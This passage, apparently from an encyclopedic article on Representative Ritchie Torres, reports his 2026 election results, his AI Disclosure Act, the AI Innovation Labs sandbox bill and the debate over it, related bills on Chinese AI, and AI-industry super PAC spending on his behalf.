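Blake, who had finished second in 2020, announced in November 2025 that he would challenge Torres again. He focused his campaign on Torres's support for Israel and on the cost of living. "The Bronx deserves better," he said in an interview quoted in Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Ritchie Torres (D) defeated Michael Blake (D) and Jose Vega (D)* (2026).

In the June 23 primaries, candidates highly critical of US support for Israel won three New York City seats, and two pro-Israel incumbents, Dan Goldman and Adriano Espaillat, lost. Torres nevertheless beat Blake by about 72% to 22%, with more than 23,000 votes, and carried Blake's old Assembly district. Hakeem Jeffries of Brooklyn, the House Democratic leader, took the result as proof that Israel was not the only issue that mattered to voters.

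The result is weaker evidence of voters' views on Israel than the margin suggests. Torres had $15 million and Blake about $500,000. Blake had been inconsistent on Israel, and neither Mayor Zohran Mamdani nor the Working Families Party endorsed him. Torres had the support of most of the Bronx's leading Democrats. In May he appeared with Mamdani to announce an expansion of a city internet program and praised the mayor's "bold vision of affordability." Assemblyman Jeffrey Dinowitz, an ally, credited Torres's attention to "bread and butter issues." On primary night Torres named the costs of housing, utilities and insurance as his priorities, according to Bronx Times' *‘Tonight, the people of the Bronx have spoken’* (2026).

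The Democratic Socialists of America, which backed some of the year's successful challengers, may challenge him in 2028. Gustavo Gordillo, a co-chair of its New York City chapter, said there was "a lot of hunger" to run against Torres and called on him to break with AIPAC and focus on his constituents.

*How the Riverdale area voted during the election* (The Riverdale Press, 2026) reports that Torres won 76.79% of 122,169 votes in the Board of Elections' unofficial count in November 2026. Some tables give about 74%, apparently because they include ballots left blank in this race. Stylo Sapaskis, the Republican, had 10.64%, and Andre Easton of the Party for Socialism and Liberation had 8.71%. Torres's share was almost the same as the 76.5% he won in 2024. That year a candidate backed by both the Republicans and the Conservatives took 21%, while in 2026 the two parties ran separately and received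 about 12% between them.

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election, and took the Senate, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Torres will be in the majority for the first time in four years, and Jeffries is in line to be Speaker. Democrats will decide which bills the Financial Services Committee takes up, though Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

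The committee's next chair is less certain. Waters, who is 88, wants the job, and Sean Casten of Illinois is challenging her, promising generational change and more attention to climate risk. In October, Bill Foster, also of Illinois, was considering a bid focused on AI. Torres and most of the committee's Democrats support Waters, while party leaders have stayed neutral, as Wu and Mueller reported in *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash* (2026). The party's Steering and Policy Committee votes on committee posts, and on December 5 Waters was still campaigning to keep hers, according to Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026).

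## AI bills and statements, 2023 to 2026

### The AI Disclosure Act

Torres introduced the AI Disclosure Act on June 5, 2023. The bill would require everything produced by generative AI, software that creates text, images, audio or video on request, to carry the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence." The release of ChatGPT six months earlier had brought generative AI to a mass audience. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had spread online and apparently caused a brief dip in the stock market, as Fox News reported.

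The *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, enforce its disclaimer requirement. A missing disclaimer would count as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties.

In his statement on the bill, Torres predicted that managing the "existential risks of AI" would be one of the central challenges for Congress in coming decades. The term usually refers to threats to human survival, but Torres may have meant something broader, since he also called AI a potential "weapon of mass disinformation, dislocation and destruction," according to Nextgov's *New bill proposes warning labels to AI-generated material*. He saw danger in both under-regulating and over-regulating, and said disclosure was "the simplest place to start" but no "magic bullet."

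The bill was much narrower than the warning that came with it, since a label can help with disinformation but does little about lost jobs or dangerous weapons. Torres did not claim it would do more, and an aide told Axios that the plan was to get its "nuts and bolts" into a larger package. Don Beyer of Virginia, another House Democrat interested in AI, thought a series of smaller bills had a better chance. Torres is not known to have linked the bill to his earlier disclosure bills on the Council.

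### Testing the disclaimer on a chatbot and a photo

The bill leaves it unclear who breaks the law when AI output lacks the disclaimer. Its wording, "generative artificial intelligence shall include" the disclaimer, puts the duty on the software itself, but only a person or a company can pay a penalty. For example, a bank's chatbot might answer a customer's question about a fee without the disclaimer. The bill does not mention the developer that built the model, the bank that put it on its website, or an employee who pastes the reply into an email.

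The FTC also probably could not have enforced Torres's bill against the bank, though it might have been able to pursue the company that supplied the chatbot. Holistic AI's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023*, an analysis by a company that helps businesses comply with AI rules, concluded that the bill would probably reach banks because the federal ban on deceptive practices applies to them. But banking regulators, not the FTC, enforce that ban against banks, and the bill gave the FTC only the jurisdiction it already had.

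It is even harder to tell whether the bill covers a retouched photo, such as a vacation picture from which someone has erased a stranger with an AI tool. Nearly all of the image still comes from the camera. The bill does not define generative AI, so the editing tool may or may not count, and it sets no threshold for how much of an image must be synthetic. If the photo is covered, it needs the same disclaimer as a picture of an event that never happened, and a viewer would learn nothing about what had changed. Readers might also stop noticing a label that appeared on almost everything.

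Axios raised several of these questions when the bill came out, including how to treat work made partly by a person and how to stop people from removing the disclaimer. It expected federal agencies to answer them. The bill allows the FTC to write regulations, but sets no deadline and gives almost no guidance.

Nancy Mace of South Carolina, one of the leading Republicans on AI in the House, told Fox News that the bill "may not be the best solution." But she supported its aim, saying that people deserve to know when they are looking at AI-generated content, especially in politics. Yvette Clarke, a Brooklyn Democrat, had already proposed a narrower rule that covered only political advertising.

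LegiScan's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* lists one cosponsor for Torres's bill, Dan Goldman, a fellow New York Democrat. The bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where Torres had no seat, and on June 9 to its Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce. It advanced no further, and BillTrack50 records it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended. Torres does not appear to have reintroduced it.

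### The AI Innovation Labs bill

Torres's other main AI bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, has advanced much further. It would set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator waives or changes some of its rules for a company during a supervised test. Arkansas Republican French Hill and Torres first introduced the bill on August 5, 2024.

A month earlier, a bipartisan working group of the Financial Services Committee had published a staff report on AI. Hill, Patrick McHenry, Maxine Waters and Stephen Lynch led the group, according to the committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. Mass Insider (2026) published an account by ACA International, the debt collectors' trade group, that traces the bill partly to the working group's recommendations. Hill is therefore a clearer link between the report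 and the bill than Torres is, and the bill is more Hill's than Torres's.

The 2024 version expired with that Congress. In July 2025 Hill, who by then chaired the full committee, reintroduced the bill as H.R. 4801 with Torres as the Democratic co-lead. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, joined them. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored it in the Senate. The Trump administration also called for sandboxes in its AI plan, released the same month.

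Torres said that the labs would give regulators "a safe and structured way to engage with cutting-edge technologies." His emphasis had changed since 2023. He now talked about "responsible innovation," consumer protection and American leadership, and did not mention existential risk. However, that subject was unlikely to come up in a joint announcement with Republicans about bank regulation, and he had already warned against over-regulating when he introduced the disclosure bill.

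### How a bank would apply

A national bank might want to use AI to decide who gets a credit card. The software might predict missed payments well but make individual decisions that the bank cannot easily explain. A federal regulation entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, so the bank would want a waiver. The steps below follow U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) as Hill introduced it, before the committee amended it in 2026.

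Seven federal agencies would each have to set up an AI Innovation Lab or assign the work to an existing office. The bank would first apply to the lab at its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote the regulation in this case, the bank would have to apply there too, and both agencies would have to agree.

The application has to identify the regulation and offer another way of complying with it. The bank might propose that employees review every rejection and write the explanations themselves. It would have to show why this alternative was essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks. It would also have to argue that the project served the public interest, improved access to financial products or protected consumers, and posed no threat to the financial system or national security. The bank would propose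 an end date and limits on the project's size, and supply a business plan and an estimate of the economic effects.

The regulator then has 120 days to decide, and can give itself another 120. It must approve the application if the bank shows that it "more likely than not" meets the requirements. If the regulator has not answered when the extension runs out, the bank gets its approval automatically. This is one of the most generous parts of the bill for applicants, because a short-staffed agency could approve a project that nobody there had properly examined.

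After approval, the Comptroller's office could enforce the regulation only as the bank's plan specified. Other financial regulators could not enforce it against the project unless the plan gave them a role. The test would have to run for at least a year. The bill sets no maximum length, but each approval would need an end date, and the agencies would write procedures for extensions.

Regulators could still act against fraud at the bank and against "unsafe or unsound" practices, the standard banking term for conduct that puts an institution at risk. They could also ask a federal court to stop a project that posed an immediate danger to consumers or a risk to financial markets.

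If the agency turned down a bank's application, it would have to give written reasons, and the bank could submit an amended application. The agency would have to wait 30 days before taking any enforcement action related to the proposed project.

Each agency would report the results to Congress every year, starting within two years of the bill becoming law and continuing for seven more. The reports could not name the companies taking part. Applications would not have to include a plan for telling customers that they are in a test, though a regulator could add this as a condition. Without it, a person refused a credit card by the AI might never learn that the usual rule had been suspended. The omission is strange because Torres, who co-led the bill, also wrote the AI Disclosure Act.

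### Objections and the 2026 vote

The main organized opposition has come from Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It and its allies sent Congress a letter at each stage of the bill. Sixty-four groups signed the first, before a committee hearing in December 2025. They accepted that AI could cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to credit, but argued that customers would see these benefits only if existing law kept applying (Americans for Financial Reform, *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation*, 2025).

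Discrimination was a central concern. An AI system that learns from past lending decisions can reproduce the bias in them, and a customer may have no way of finding out. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, warned that Latino and working-class borrowers could lose access to affordable credit, a warning that applies to much of NY-15. Patrick Woodall, the coalition's managing director for policy, said banks could miss growing risks by relying on AI that underestimated their exposure, as the industry had missed the risk in subprime mortgages before the financial crisis.

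The letter also overstated the bill's reach when it said that the bill offered "broad immunity for unlawful practices." A company would get relief only from the regulation named in its application, and would have to follow the alternative plan. Whether a company could also escape a statute is less clear than either side suggests. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that applicants may ask to waive regulations or statutes, but the bill's application section mentions only regulations. The law against discrimination in lending would therefore presumably still apply even if an agency waived some of the rules implementing it.

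The coalition makes a stronger case about how the bill divides the risk. Customers would be exposed to a faulty system without having chosen the test. The bill as introduced does not make compensating them a condition of approval, and it has no exception for fair-lending rules.

The sponsors reply that a sandbox is a form of oversight. Hill said at the committee's meeting in May 2026 that it allows "regulators and innovators to learn together," and Gottheimer said in 2025 that the bill would put guardrails around experiments. An agency that has watched a small test with agreed limits should be able to write better rules than one that first hears of a product when something goes wrong. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the agency having enough staff and independence to refuse weak applications.

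Both sides agree that financial companies have used AI under the existing rules for years. Senator Mike Rounds, who leads the bill in the Senate, thinks companies now need more room to try new products. The coalition sees the same history as evidence that companies do not need waivers. The sponsors could answer by naming a useful product that a particular regulation had kept off the market, but their joint announcement includes no example.

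On May 12, 2026, the coalition sent another letter, this time with 89 other groups, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway* (2026). The committee approved the bill the next day by 33 votes to 19. ACA International called this strong bipartisan support, which overstates it. The same day, the committee passed three other technology and fraud bills, two by 52 to 0 and one by 52 to 1, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026). Republicans held about 30 of the committee's seats, so at least a few Democrats must have voted for H.R. 4801, but most of the votes against it probably came from Torres's own party.

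The committee formally reported the amended bill to the House on June 24, according to U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), which made it available for a floor vote. On July 22, Senate Republicans gave the idea another way to become law by adding AI innovation labs to their version of the CLARITY Act, a large bill on cryptocurrency regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The House had passed its own version of that bill in July 2025 by 294 to 134.

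Attaching the labs to a bill that many members already wanted could make them law without a separate vote. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 groups asked Senate leaders to remove the language. The CLARITY Act was still pending in the Senate in August, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026). If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

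### Chinese AI and industry money

Torres has played a smaller part in bills on Chinese AI. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which Gottheimer and the Illinois Republican Darin LaHood introduced in February 2025, would keep the Chinese company's chatbot off federal devices. The broader No Adversarial AI Act, from June 2025, would have the government list AI systems from China and other adversary countries and, with some exceptions, stop federal agencies from using them. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House select committee on China, wrote that bill, and Torres cosponsored it. Neither bill would stop businesses or private citizens from using Chinese models.

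By 2026, Congress was also considering AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In September, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and shut down unauthorized agents in their networks, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Torres has worked with both men on other legislation but did not join them in introducing this bill.

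The AI industry nevertheless regards him as an ally. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, endorsed him in May 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The group wants one federal policy on AI instead of different laws in each state. Like Jobs for New York, the PAC that backed him in 2013, it spends independently of candidates. By June it had spent more than $982,000 on advertising for Torres through its Democratic affiliate, and the total later passed $1 million, according to Common Dreams. That was about twice what Blake had for his whole primary campaign.

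The same group spent $5.7 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan, who had helped pass New York's law regulating AI developers. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive group that tracks the spending, said candidates who call for regulation while accepting such support have "lost credibility."

Torres was co-leading the sandbox bill a year before the super PAC existed, so the group's money cannot explain why he took up the bill. He did not control the spending, but it shows that the industry expected him to be useful. Axios noted that he and the two other Democrats endorsed that day had all said AI needs regulation, citing concerns such as privacy, security and jobs. The endorsement does not commit him to the group's position on state laws.

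Torres has one short AI bill of his own, which never got a hearing, and co-led another, so Common Dreams was generous in describing him as one of the most active legislators on AI. His office also says little about AI publicly. None of the 25 press releases it listed between May 19 and October 22, 2026, has AI in its title, though the House report on H.R. 4801 and the Senate's decision to take up the labs both came in that period.
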